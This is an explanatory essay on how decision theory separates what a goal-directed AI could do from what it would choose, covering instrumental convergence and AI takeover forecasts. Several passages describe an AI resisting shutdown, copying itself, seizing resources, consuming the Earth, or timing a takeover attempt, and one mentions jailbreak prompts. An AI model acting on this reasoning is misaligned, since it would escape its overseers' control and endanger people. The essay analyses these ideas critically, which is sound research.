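# What a goal-directed AI could do and what it would choose to do

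## Options, goals and choices

A goal-directed AI is an artificial system that chooses its actions by the outcomes it expects from them. Its abilities and surroundings determine what it could do, and its goals help determine which of those things it will do. The difference matters in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many forecasts in the field start with something a powerful system would be able to do, such as gaining control over humanity against its will (a "takeover"), and conclude that the system would do it. Whether it would depends on how it chooses, and the standard model of choice comes from decision theory, which philosophers and economists both study.

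In that model an agent (a person, a robot, a program) has a set of options, the courses of action open to it in its situation. An option may be a single act or a whole policy, meaning a plan that covers every situation the agent may meet. The agent also has beliefs about what each option would lead to, in the form of probabilities, and a ranking of the possible outcomes. A utility function puts that ranking into numbers, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

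EU(X) = Σ U(O) × Cr(O | X)

Here X is the option, the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, U(O) is the utility of outcome O, and Cr(O | X) is the agent's credence (its degree of belief) that O occurs, given that it takes X. An option is optimal if no other available option has a higher expected utility. The model predicts that the agent takes an optimal option.

*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz, 2020) starts from the observation that someone who knew everything a rational agent believed and wanted still couldn't predict what it would do without also knowing its options.

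### A coffee errand

Suppose an office worker sends a robot assistant to fetch a cup of coffee. The assistant can walk to the café across the street, use the unreliable coffee machine in the office kitchen, or take a full cup from a colleague's desk. Each option has a utility for the assistant.

| Option | What the assistant expects | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Café | 90%: coffee in fifteen minutes (9). 10%: café closed, no coffee (0) | 8.1 |
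| Kitchen machine | 70%: coffee in five minutes (10). 30%: machine jams, no coffee (0) | 7.0 |
| Colleague's cup | 50%: coffee at once, nobody notices (10). 50%: coffee at once and a furious colleague (−20) | −5.0 |

The assistant goes to the café. It could have used the machine or taken the cup, and taking the cup was the surest way to get coffee.

A change in any of the inputs can change the choice, even if the assistant's arms, wheels and software skills stay the same. If a technician has just serviced the machine and the assistant now gives it a 95% chance of working, the kitchen scores 9.5 and beats the café. If the café has shut for the holidays and the assistant knows it, the kitchen wins with its old score of 7, which was too low when the café was open. And if the assistant cares only about how fast the coffee comes, and not about the colleague's fury, taking the cup scores a full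 10 and the assistant takes it.

(The size of the numbers has no meaning in itself. Doubling all of them, or adding five to each, changes no choice. Their relative spacing is what counts, and it counts for a lot. With the penalty at −20, the cup still wins once the chance of discovery drops below about 6%. This utility function puts a price on the quarrel; it doesn't forbid the theft.)

### Four questions inside the word "can"

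Asking whether the assistant could have made coffee in the kitchen raises at least four questions. Is the act physically possible, or is the machine out of water? Does the assistant have the skill to work the machine? Does it consider the machine at all, or does its search for plans find only cafés? And does it prefer the machine to everything else it has considered? If the answer to any of these is no, the machine stays idle, so an observer who sees only the idle machine can't tell which condition failed.

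The observer should still want to know which kind of "no" it is, because the four kinds last for different lengths of time. Practice may supply a missing skill. A passing remark that there's a machine in the kitchen may be enough to reveal an overlooked option. A preference can change as soon as the café closes.

The word "can" in ordinary English doesn't clearly separate what an agent is able to do from what it would choose to do. Schwarz notes that in one sense a pianist can play the piano even with no piano in the room, and in another sense someone with a prior engagement can't accept an invitation. He wants a narrower sense for decision theory. A person who has fallen out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever they believe or desire, while a hiker at a junction will go left or right depending on their beliefs and desires. Schwarz therefore counts an act as something the agent can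 do if some possible variation in its beliefs and desires would produce a decision that brings the act about. The agent's actual desires don't affect what its options are, so turning left is an option even for a hiker who has every reason to turn right and certainly will.

Schwarz concedes that "possible variation" is vague. For example, it is unclear whether wanting to touch a spider is a possible variation of the desires of someone with a severe fear of spiders. The same doubt seems to arise for an AI system trained to be very strongly averse to some act, and it isn't obvious how to settle it.

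### Options as the agent sees them

An agent weighs its options under some description, and the wrong description can reverse the result. In Schwarz's example, a walker finds a shrub that looks like a blueberry bush but might be a tutsan, whose berries Schwarz treats as poisonous. If the walker thinks there is a 30% chance of tutsan, and a blueberry has a utility of 5 and poisoning a utility of −100, then "eat a berry from this bush" has an expected utility of 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 100 = −26.5, and the walker doesn't eat. But suppose the berries are in fact blueberries, and an observer who knows this lists the option as "eat a blueberry". The chance of poisoning is then about zero and the option scores 5, so the model wrongly predicts that the walker eats, because the description includes a fact the walker didn't have.

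A description can also hold too little. "Eat something" fails to separate the berry from the cracker in the walker's bag. Schwarz therefore asks that the options leave out whatever the agent is unsure of and still tell apart all the acts it could perform, and he shows that the two demands pull against each other. His hardest case is an expert marksman, who controls the rifle so finely that he is in effect choosing between thousands of settings of his joints, none of which he could name. (The marksman also shows that "considering" an option needn't be a conscious affair. Decision theory, on Schwarz's view, is about which option best fits an agent's aims and information, whatever passes through its mind.)

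Schwarz's own solution borrows from robotics. A robot that sends its motors the command for "left" may slip on a wet floor or run into a glass wall, so strictly it can choose only to send the command, not to move left. Schwarz treats each such internal command as a bare label to which the robot attaches probabilities, such as an 80% chance of moving left and a 20% chance of staying put. If the floor turns out to be slippery, the robot revises the probabilities but keeps the label. He suggests that people are the same in principle, with decisions in place of motor commands.

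A forecaster's list of an agent's options may differ from the agent's own list. Schwarz imagines an agent that believes its options are A and B when they are really A and C, with B and C both better than A. A forecaster shouldn't predict C, because the agent doesn't know about it, or B, because the agent can't do it. Likewise, a full coffee pot in the next room makes no difference to what an assistant does if the assistant doesn't know it's there.

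A program's code and input already determine what it will output, so in one sense it can only do one thing. *Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains how it can still have options, using the example of a simple planning program. The program keeps a growing list of the states it knows how to reach, and it has to work out where various actions would lead before it can rank them. It can't skip to the action it is bound to output, because it finds that action by ranking. Its options are the actions it evaluates, and "it could bring about X" means that X would follow if it output a certain action. In the same sense, a man can truthfully say that he could jump off a cliff, even if nothing in his brain will ever lead him to choose it. The "could" in "I could have a heart attack at any time" is different, because it is about probability. The account fits less well when a procedure evaluates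 nothing. For example, a chess program that only looks up a stored reply to each position doesn't compare alternatives during play, and any comparison happened earlier, in the process that produced the table.

Even with the same options and payoffs, an agent's choice can depend on how it works out what an untaken action would lead to. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes two identical programs that must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory, the academic standard, holds the other program's action fixed while varying this one's. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the program should defect. But identical programs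 produce identical outputs, and an agent that reasons from this fact compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory formal method for such cases. The two ways of reasoning agree on most errands, where no copy of the agent is involved.

### Capability and propensity

People who test AI systems rarely have a utility function to examine, so they use two simpler concepts, capability and propensity. A capability is something a system can do if it tries, or if someone makes it try. A propensity is how often a system does something when it is able to and is free to do otherwise. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes the difference as what a subject can do versus what it tends to do.

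The definition of capability depends heavily on the phrase "if it tries". In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they don't assume that language models are agents. On this account, a single failure or success proves little. An expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries will still get some wrong in bad light, and a model instructed to answer 57 to everything will be right about 23 + 34 without adding the numbers. Harding and Sharadin also point to "jailbreak" prompts, which get models to answer harmful requests that they normally refuse. These prompts change how the tester elicits the capability, which the model already had.

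More of a capability never hurts performance, at least in the usual models. Propensities behave differently, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected payments are $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system goes for the $500, an over-cautious one takes the $10, and both may be perfectly able to do the multiplication. The standard formula from educational testing makes the chance of success rise steadily with ability θ, as σ(a(θ − b)), where b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharp the transition is, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. For propensities Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

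P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

θ is now the strength of the tendency, and A is a scaling factor. The curve is high between the limits b₁ and b₂ and falls on either side. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the capability formula. In tests on language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also makes this distinction. According to a summary by the law firm BCLP, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code treats capabilities (such as offensive hacking and evading human oversight) and propensities (such as lawlessness and misalignment with human intent) as separate sources of systemic risk.

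A propensity differs from a goal because it describes what a system does under certain conditions, not why. The coffee assistant never takes the colleague's cup when the chance of discovery is 50% and always takes it when the chance is 5%, though its utility function is the same in both cases. A tester who ran only the first condition would correctly report a propensity of zero, but might badly misjudge what the assistant would do in an empty office.

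### Two faulty inferences

The fact that an AI could do something doesn't show that it would, because that also depends on its motives. LessWrong's *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum on reasoning and AI, illustrates this with a deliberately silly argument that it traces to a 2006 essay by Yudkowsky. The argument is that a superintelligence, a mind far beyond the human level, could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The forum's older version of the entry adds two arguments that people make in earnest and that also leave out motive. One is that nobody should build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity, and the other is that somebody should build one because it could develop medicines that save millions of lives. Each argument needs the extra premise that the AI would decide to do what it could do.

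In his commentary *Colin Allen on Yudkowsky's "Friendly Artificial Intelligence"*, Allen takes Yudkowsky to be attributing the fallacy to anyone who predicts a strongly utopian or dystopian outcome. That goes too far, because a forecaster who gives a reason to expect the motive hasn't committed the fallacy, and that reason should be judged on its merits. A conclusion can also be true even if an argument for it is bad.

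The other faulty inference is that an AI would choose an option because it would help achieve the AI's goal. This inference is more tempting because it does include a goal. It bears directly on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different final goals would choose some of the same means. Showing that money or computing power is useful for almost any goal doesn't show that agents would choose to acquire it. The assistant on its errand wanted coffee, and taking the cup on the desk would have been the fastest and surest way in the building to get it, but that option scored 13.1 points lower than walking across the street.

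## Comparing an action with the best alternative

Using the kitchen machine scored 7.0, which was better than doing nothing, but the café scored higher still, so the coffee assistant didn't use the machine. To predict whether an agent will take an action, a forecaster has to compare the action with the agent's best alternative, which is the option the agent ranks highest among those that don't include the action.

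Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a trip to San Francisco in *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the online encyclopedia Arbital. A traveller could get there by paying Yudkowsky $20,000 for a plane ticket. If the trip is worth $50,000 to the traveller, buying that ticket beats staying at home by $30,000. But someone else is selling a ticket for $400, which would leave the traveller $49,600 ahead, so a traveller who knows about both sellers won't pay the $20,000.

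Often the question is about a whole class of actions, such as whether the traveller will fly at all. Then the best member of the class is the one that counts. If X is the class and π stands for a policy, the agent acts within X only if

max EU(π) for π in X ≥ max EU(π) for π outside X

The $400 ticket is the best way to fly, so the traveller will fly only if it is better than the best train, the best lift from a friend and a video call from home. The $20,000 ticket isn't part of this comparison, so its price doesn't show that the traveller won't fly.

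A single better alternative is enough to refute a prediction of this kind. Establishing the prediction takes much more work, because the forecaster needs some reason to think that no alternative is better, including those the forecaster hasn't thought of.

### Agents that don't miss the better plan

A traveller who has never heard of the $400 seller might well pay $20,000, so the refutation works only if the agent also finds the better alternative. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines a kind of agent that is guaranteed to do so. An agent is instrumentally efficient, relative to some observer and within some domain, if its strategy always does at least as well by its own preferences as the best strategy the observer can think of. It is epistemically efficient if the observer can't predict whether its estimates will be too high or too low.

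Neither property means knowing everything. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms there are in a star. But an observer shouldn't expect its estimate to be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning as the observer and correct the error itself. The closest everyday parallel is the price of heavily traded shares. Those prices can be badly wrong, and sometimes they crash, but anyone who thinks they can reliably predict 10% moves over a month is mistaken.

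Markets offer no such parallel for instrumental efficiency, because they set prices and don't choose strategies. Nobody knows how to spend $100 million on a well-traded market and get back a design for a nuclear plant that no engineer could improve on. Companies do choose strategies, but they aren't instrumentally efficient. A company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive whom many investors had wanted removed for years. The mistake lasted that long because those investors had no way to profit from correcting it.

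Suppose someone predicts that a paperclip maximizer (an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible) will follow strategy X, but a critic sees a strategy Y that should yield more paperclips. If the AI is instrumentally efficient relative to the critic, then either the AI won't use X, Y has a flaw that the critic missed, or X yields more than people thought.

The size of the gap between M and N also matters. Suppose the critic estimates that X would yield one million paperclips (M) and Y would yield three million (N). If the AI does X, then X must be at least as good as Y, so the critic must have overrated Y and underrated X by a combined total of at least two million paperclips. Because that would be a large error, the critic should have predicted that the AI wouldn't do X.

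(This reasoning takes it for granted that the AI wants paperclips and that it is efficient. With a real system an observer may be unsure of both. A choice that looks poor might then mean that the observer has the wrong idea of the goal, or simply that the system blundered.)

But the critic shouldn't predict Y, because some third strategy may beat both. Suppose an observer of the coffee errand knew about the kitchen machine and the colleague's cup but not the café. They could correctly rule out the cup, but they would be wrong to predict that the assistant would use the machine. They could safely predict that the assistant would find something worth at least 7.0 to it. This lower bound holds even if the observer has no idea how the assistant will reach it.

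Arbital applies the same reasoning to a superintelligent paperclip maximizer that nobody opposes at the start. Suppose it could make 10^55 paperclips by spreading as far as possible and converting all the matter it reached. Then we should expect it to end up with at least 10^55, whichever strategy it chooses. Anyone who predicts that it will leave some of the matter alone has to explain how that would produce more paperclips. Yudkowsky therefore rejects the idea that such agents would generally trade with humans and respect their property, since he sees no way for them to make 10^55 paperclips while doing so.

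How much the argument proves depends on whether the agent can actually use the straightforward strategy, so it relies heavily on the agent being "initially unopposed". If people can stop the maximizer from spreading, the lower bound falls to whatever the maximizer could get despite them, which might be less than it would get by trading.

### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

It may seem odd to be confident about where an agent will end up and ignorant of how it will get there. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into the ignorance when he proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor replied that he couldn't write it, and neither could anyone else. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* turns the lesson into a general claim: in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent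 one. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, was going to move could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. (Working through its program by hand for a few million years doesn't count. The principle is about unaided prediction.)

But the stronger Deep Blue gets, the surer we can be that it will win. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a more everyday example. A visitor to a strange city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor has no idea which way the car will turn at each junction, but is confident that it will arrive at the airport, and would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of town. The visitor needs to know only that the friend wants to reach the airport, can drive and knows the way. One reader commented that this isn't strange, because every control system works that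 way. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on. That seems right, but the pattern is still just as useful.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, named for this combination of ignorance and confidence, includes a thought experiment. On every turn, an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The observer's forecasts of the next move are the same for both programs, yet the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely, the move is probably bad, but the same move from Deep Blue is probably better than anything the observer saw, and the observer should expect to lose sooner.

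None of this applies to noughts and crosses, where anyone can learn the best play and a superhuman player would have no advantage. Unpredictability alone also doesn't show that an AI is more capable than people. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that an AI might surprise people because it searches among plans they find hard to think about, and still be less competent than they are overall.

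A forecaster can also predict what kind of action the agent will take, which falls between predicting its next move and predicting the final result. The inequality above shows why such a prediction is safer when the kind is broader. Adding options to class X can't make the best option inside it worse or the best option outside it better. Arbital compares "acquire resources" with "acquire resources by mining them using pickaxes". It's hard to think of a plan for making the most paperclips that doesn't involve acquiring resources, but very easy to think of a better way to acquire them than mining with pickaxes.

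The broad prediction that an AI would acquire resources is less informative than a prediction of how it would do so, since an agent can acquire resources by robbing a bank or by earning a salary. Showing that an AI would want more resources therefore doesn't show that it would take them by force. That requires a separate argument that force would serve the AI's goals better than the best alternative.

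### Chess engines then and now

Arbital's articles on efficiency date from about 2015 and 2016 and use chess programs as their main example. *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* says that a program from 1985 might have had habits that a person could spot, such as moving its queen more often than winning required. By 2015, an ordinary player could no longer find such habits and could explain a move only by saying that it probably led to a win. But Arbital didn't describe the programs as efficient relative to all of humanity. They sometimes made real mistakes, and a strong human with hours to think might still have found a better move.

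Correspondence chess gives some idea of how that has changed, because its players have days to consider each move and the international federation lets them use any software they like. Players therefore gain an edge through what they can add to the software. Leonardo Ljubicic, who had just become the 28th world champion with four wins and twelve draws, attributed success to patience and to giving the computer more good ideas than the opponent did (The Washington Times, 2016).

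Jon Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes a win of that kind from 2017. Against the reigning Russian champion, he played a twelfth move that people and programs had both missed because it seemed at first to lose a piece. He writes that programs built on neural networks have since made such wins very rare. Edwards went on to win the 32nd world championship, with two wins in the final. One resulted from a clerical error, and the other, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The other 120 games produced one ordinary win. In the next final, which finished in 2025, ten players shared the title.

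These draws suggest that people can now hardly ever improve on a program's move by enough to win a game. They don't prove that the programs play perfectly, because chess between strong players tends towards a draw, and someone who finds a slightly better move will usually still draw.

Other programs can expose mistakes in a chess program that already plays better than any human. When Stockfish 18, the leading free chess engine, was released in January 2026, its developers described it as stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware. They released version 19 in September and reported a gain of up to 44 Elo points, which corresponds to taking about 56% of the points in a match between the two versions. Version 18 must therefore have been making mistakes that version 19 could exploit.

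There are even positions that a beginner may judge better than the engine does. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, an essay written before these releases, shows a "fortress", in which the weaker side has shut itself in and can't be dislodged. White has extra pieces but no way to use them, so the game is obviously a draw. The engine rated it as a win for White until its search reached the point where the game would be drawn under the rule limiting play to fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. Version 18 evaluates fortresses much better, according to its developers. But the older versions easily beat every human opponent, even though they weren't efficient relative to all of those opponents in all positions.

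### How much efficiency a forecast needs

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a related objection in the comments on Arbital's efficiency article. He had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that depended on epistemic efficiency. As he understood it, efficiency meant roughly being smarter than people in every way, while most discussions were about systems that are smarter in some ways. Neither the safety problem nor a system's economic value seemed to him to change in kind when the system crossed that threshold. He thought efficiency would be sufficient for many interesting things but necessary for almost none of them. He added that assuming an AI is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier, and he was willing to start from a weaker assumption, such as efficiency relative to an average college graduate.

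Yudkowsky replied that enough raw cognitive power would very plausibly lead to efficiency. He also valued the idea as a short answer to people who say that a highly capable AI will do X to get Y when a human could think of a better way to get Y. He agreed that the assumption is often stronger than the conclusion requires. But he thought that an AI that was efficient in no domain could be ignored, since it couldn't even play superhuman chess.

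The fortress positions are evidence against that last remark, and Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about what makes an AI powerful or dangerous. A weaker form of Yudkowsky's use of the concept still works. A forecaster can reject X because Y is better without assuming that the AI matches all of humanity at everything. The forecaster only has to assume that this AI would think of Y and be able to carry it out. That assumption is modest if anybody would think of Y within five minutes, but much bolder if a team of specialists needed a year to come up with it. Even the modest assumption can be wrong for an agent whose blind spots differ from ours, as Stockfish's did.

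### Kind plans and terrible plans

People who hear about the paperclip maximizer often think of reasons for it to keep humanity around. It could trade with us, or let us go on accumulating varied experience in case that helped us make good suggestions. Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* grants that such plans would produce some paperclips. But it replies to the second that the AI could take all human brains apart, archive the information and simulate far more varied minds in far more varied circumstances. Sparing us for our suggestions would therefore produce more paperclips than doing nothing, but fewer than this horrible alternative.

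The article compares the person making these arguments with an employee who tells the boss that a raise would be good for the company. If the boss answers that the money would do more good if spent on computers, the employee starts to find fault with computers. An imaginary paperclip maximizer never refuses, as a real boss can, so the argument can go on seeming persuasive. Arbital suggests replacing the imagined mind with a time machine that outputs whatever leads to the most paperclips. There is then nobody to persuade, and the only question is which action results in more paperclips. Before the 1960s, some biologists made a similar mistake about natural selection. They argued that it would produce a pleasant outcome, in which animals restrained their own breeding so as not to overburden the environment.

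*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument without the paperclip example. Even if a superintelligence benefited from diverse advice, it could design AI minds that were more diverse than people and took less energy to run. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* questions whether people would become useless so easily, and points out that ants are useless to us only because we can't communicate with them.

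These replies to the kind plans assume that the AI can already carry out the better plan easily. An AI that relies on people to run its power stations may rank killing them far below paying them. Its good behaviour would then depend on its current options, much as the coffee assistant's trip to the café depended on the café being open.

Frightening predictions have to pass the same test, and some fail. In the film *The Matrix*, machines farm people for electricity, but people are a very poor source of it, so an efficient AI would generate power another way. It also wouldn't enslave people for their labour if machines could do the work with fewer resources. If people are almost never the best means to an end, the AI would have no reason to adopt most uses of them, cruel or kind.

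Yudkowsky and Soares's own prediction is harder to dismiss. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also from the book's online material, they write that if humanity rushes into building smarter-than-human AI, the most likely outcome is that the AI consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity. For an AI to choose this, the best plan that consumes the Earth has to be better by the AI's actual goals than the best plan that doesn't, after subtracting any losses from a fight. It isn't enough that the Earth's matter would be useful. For an unopposed paperclip maximizer, consuming the Earth looks clearly better. This is much less clear for an AI that people could defeat, that wants only a limited amount of something, or that cares about people a little.

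If someone's predictions are safe only when the best way to make paperclips involves acquiring no more resources, Arbital asks them to state that assumption clearly. It seems fair to ask the same of anyone whose forecast of catastrophe is right only if the AI has no better peaceful plan.

Detailed stories of how an AI would take over, perhaps with an engineered virus, probably don't describe what it would actually do. Finding a hole in such a story therefore doesn't show that takeover is impossible. If the plan has no holes, it follows only that the AI could do at least that well if it tried, and it might still prefer to wait. Suppose the AI values control of the world at 100 and failure at 0. A plan with a 60% chance of success then has an expected value of 60, which is far better than doing nothing forever but worse than behaving well for another year and then trying with a 90% chance.

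## Why different goals can favour the same actions

A forecaster who compares an action with the best alternative has to know what the agent wants. The goals were given in the examples of the coffee errand and the paperclip maximizer, but nobody knows what a future superintelligence would want. Instrumental convergence, if it is real, partly solves this problem. If the best plans for most goals share an action, a forecaster can expect that action without knowing the goal.

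An Arbital article describes explorers who find giant metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. They can't tell what the pipes and cables are for, but they can tell that somebody built them, because they move materials and energy efficiently, which is useful for making cars, computers and many other things. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of drivers, who have many different destinations but almost all stop for fuel. Getting fuel is an instrumental goal, which a driver has only because it helps with something else. Reaching the destination is a final goal, wanted for its own sake, or is at least closer to being one.

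In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In a conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He said that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

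Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into a general thesis. He argued that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He paired this with the "orthogonality thesis", that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a forecaster can infer almost nothing about an AI's final goals from its high intelligence, and instrumental goals are one of the few things left to predict.

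### Survival and unchanged goals

Suppose the chess robot's goal is to win as many games as possible over the coming years. It can't win games after someone has destroyed it, so plans in which it keeps running lead to more wins, and it ranks them higher. To rank plans this way, it needs only a goal about the future and some ability to help achieve that goal, and it doesn't have to fear death or value its own existence.

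When those conditions fail, an agent loses its reason to survive. For example, a coffee assistant that only wants to make today's cup gains nothing by stopping a technician from switching it off tonight. Bostrom adds that software can copy itself, so an agent may not care whether a particular copy or machine survives. According to Arbital, a paperclip maximizer wants the future to contain capable agents that want paperclips, and its own survival is just one way to achieve this. It should therefore be willing to let a better paperclip maximizer replace it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also gives the counterexample of an agent whose only goal is to end its own existence.

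The robot has a similar reason to preserve its goals. When it considers a change to its own software, it predicts what its future self would do and scores the result with the utility function it has now. A change that made it prefer draughts would lead it to win fewer games of chess, so that change scores badly. Bostrom considers preserving goals more fundamental than survival for software agents, which may switch bodies easily. This reasoning applies only to final goals, since any sensible agent drops an instrumental goal when it learns that the goal no longer helps.

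The argument depends on the robot using its present utility function. An agent that counted how well it met whatever goals it had later would have reason to give itself a goal that is very easy to satisfy. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. In the expected-utility model, though, the agent ranks every plan, including plans that change its goals, by what it wants when it chooses.

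Even then, changing a goal can be the best way to achieve it. Suppose a deal would bring a paperclip maximizer 1,000 extra paperclips if it kept its word and 1,500 if it cheated. A partner who can inspect its goals sees that it would cheat, and refuses the deal. If the maximizer makes keeping its promises a final goal, and lets the partner check, it gets 1,000 extra paperclips instead of none. Bostrom allows for such cases, which he calls social signalling. He also allows that an agent may change its goals because others have preferences about them, or because it wants to become, say, more compassionate, and that it may delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. Omohundro mentions storage too, along with a case he credits to Carl Shulman, in which an agent comes to want revenge, even when taking it leaves the agent worse off,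 to deter attackers.

Gallow describes an agent that wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Each press of the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and each press of the right button changes it back. If it protects its goal, it never presses either button. If it lets its goal change, half of its presses are on the left.

### Self-improvement and resources

An improvement to an agent's own reasoning can help with every later decision. Suppose an upgrade takes the coffee assistant 30 minutes to install and saves it 3 minutes on each errand. Over a thousand errands, it saves nearly 50 hours. If there is only one errand, the upgrade makes the coffee arrive 27 minutes later, so the assistant should not install it. Gallow makes the same point with an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible.

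Omohundro also expects agents to remove inconsistencies from their own preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles, wasting time and energy without ending up better off. Bostrom is less convinced that such arguments give agents a general reason to remove inconsistencies. Writing about inconsistent probabilities, he notes that an agent loses little by keeping them, and saves some effort, if it refuses all bets or expects to meet no clever bookmakers.

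Bostrom also allows that an agent may not want more intelligence or knowledge if it has reliable advisers, if learning takes too many resources, or if one of its goals is to remain ignorant of something. (The sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain after it fixes itself permanently to a rock.) He is confident that an agent would value cognitive improvement very highly in one special case, when it has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes.

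His list also includes resources and better technology, for much the same reason. Computing and building both take matter, energy, space and time. Arbital argues that if for every plan there is another that uses one more joule and scores slightly higher, the best plan uses all the energy the agent can get. An agent that wants paperclips or diamonds can use more energy to make more of them. An agent that wants a button to stay pressed can use another star's worth of energy to raise the probability that it does from 0.999 to 0.9999.

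Gains that small are worth pursuing only if they take almost no resources. Bostrom expects the resources needed to fall steeply once an agent can launch a probe that copies itself, since one successful launch could eventually settle a large part of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet might then want distant matter to build computers and defences. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could also keep using resources to check that it had made 32, if it had no better use for them.

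Bostrom writes that expansion may not be worth the resources for an agent that lacks such efficient technology or has rivals of similar power. An agent that starts late may find that others have taken everything within reach. Arbital makes an exception for an agent that has a limited task and a penalty in its utility function for affecting the rest of the world. Such an agent would probably acquire about as much as the task needs and then stop.

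### Splitting the policies in two

Bostrom's phrase "a wide range of final goals" doesn't settle how wide the range must be, or whether the agent might have a better option. Arbital proposes a stricter test, which repeats the comparison between policies that include X and policies that don't for every possible goal. X is convergent if, for most goals, the best policy includes X:

argmax EU_k(π) ∈ X, for most goals k

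Here EU_k is expected utility for an agent with goal k, and argmax picks out the policy that maximises it. Arbital sets "most" at 90%, a threshold it describes as arbitrary. It suggests counting over all the workable utility functions that fit into a computer program of between 20 and 1,000 bits. It doesn't carry out the count, and relies on an intuitive judgement of the result.

The following invented scores show how the test works with "acquiring more resources" as X. Each score is out of 100, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

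| Final goal | Best policy that includes X | Best policy that leaves X out |
|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 100 | 5 |
| Make diamonds | 100 | 4 |
| Keep a button pressed | 99.99 | 99.9 |
| Build a happy civilization | 100 | 20 |
| Deliver one quart of milk quickly | 60 | 95 |

Acquiring resources is the better choice for four of the five goals, or 80%, which is below Arbital's threshold. If the list included four more errands like the milk delivery, it would be the better choice for only four of nine. A claim about "most possible goals" therefore has no definite meaning without a rule for counting them. The test also ignores how much better the better choice is. The button agent prefers acquiring resources by 0.09 points, so a very small dislike of dismantling stars would reverse that preference.

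The definition doesn't require an agent to want X for its own sake. Arbital gives the example of plane passengers, who all bought tickets because they want to get somewhere. It would be a mistake to infer that they enjoy buying tickets and will probably buy another if offered one. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for a related reason. Most people in modern societies have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it.

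This affects what a forecaster should expect in unusual situations. A strong chess program seems to protect its pawns, and it will give one up at once if that makes checkmate more likely. Likewise, a paperclip maximizer that seems greedy for metal wouldn't tear down a working paperclip factory to get more of it, at least until the factory had done its job. (Evolution did give people some separate drives of this kind. Curiosity is one, and people often satisfy it when the information is of no use to them.)

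The definition also covers the whole range of possible goals, so it doesn't predict what any particular system will do. Someone who treasures an oak tree won't cut it down for timber, even if most possible utility functions would favour doing so. Developers also don't choose goals at random, so a kind of goal that is rare among all possible goals could still be common in the AIs they build. Arbital accepts that developers might succeed in deliberately building an AI that doesn't acquire resources, but says that this would take engineering effort and that the AI would acquire resources by default if the effort failed. How much this default matters in practice therefore depends on how well developers can control the goals of the AIs they build.

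### From useful to likely

Bostrom infers what many agents are likely to pursue from what would help them. Gallow rejects this inference, which also gave the wrong answer about the colleague's cup. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway.

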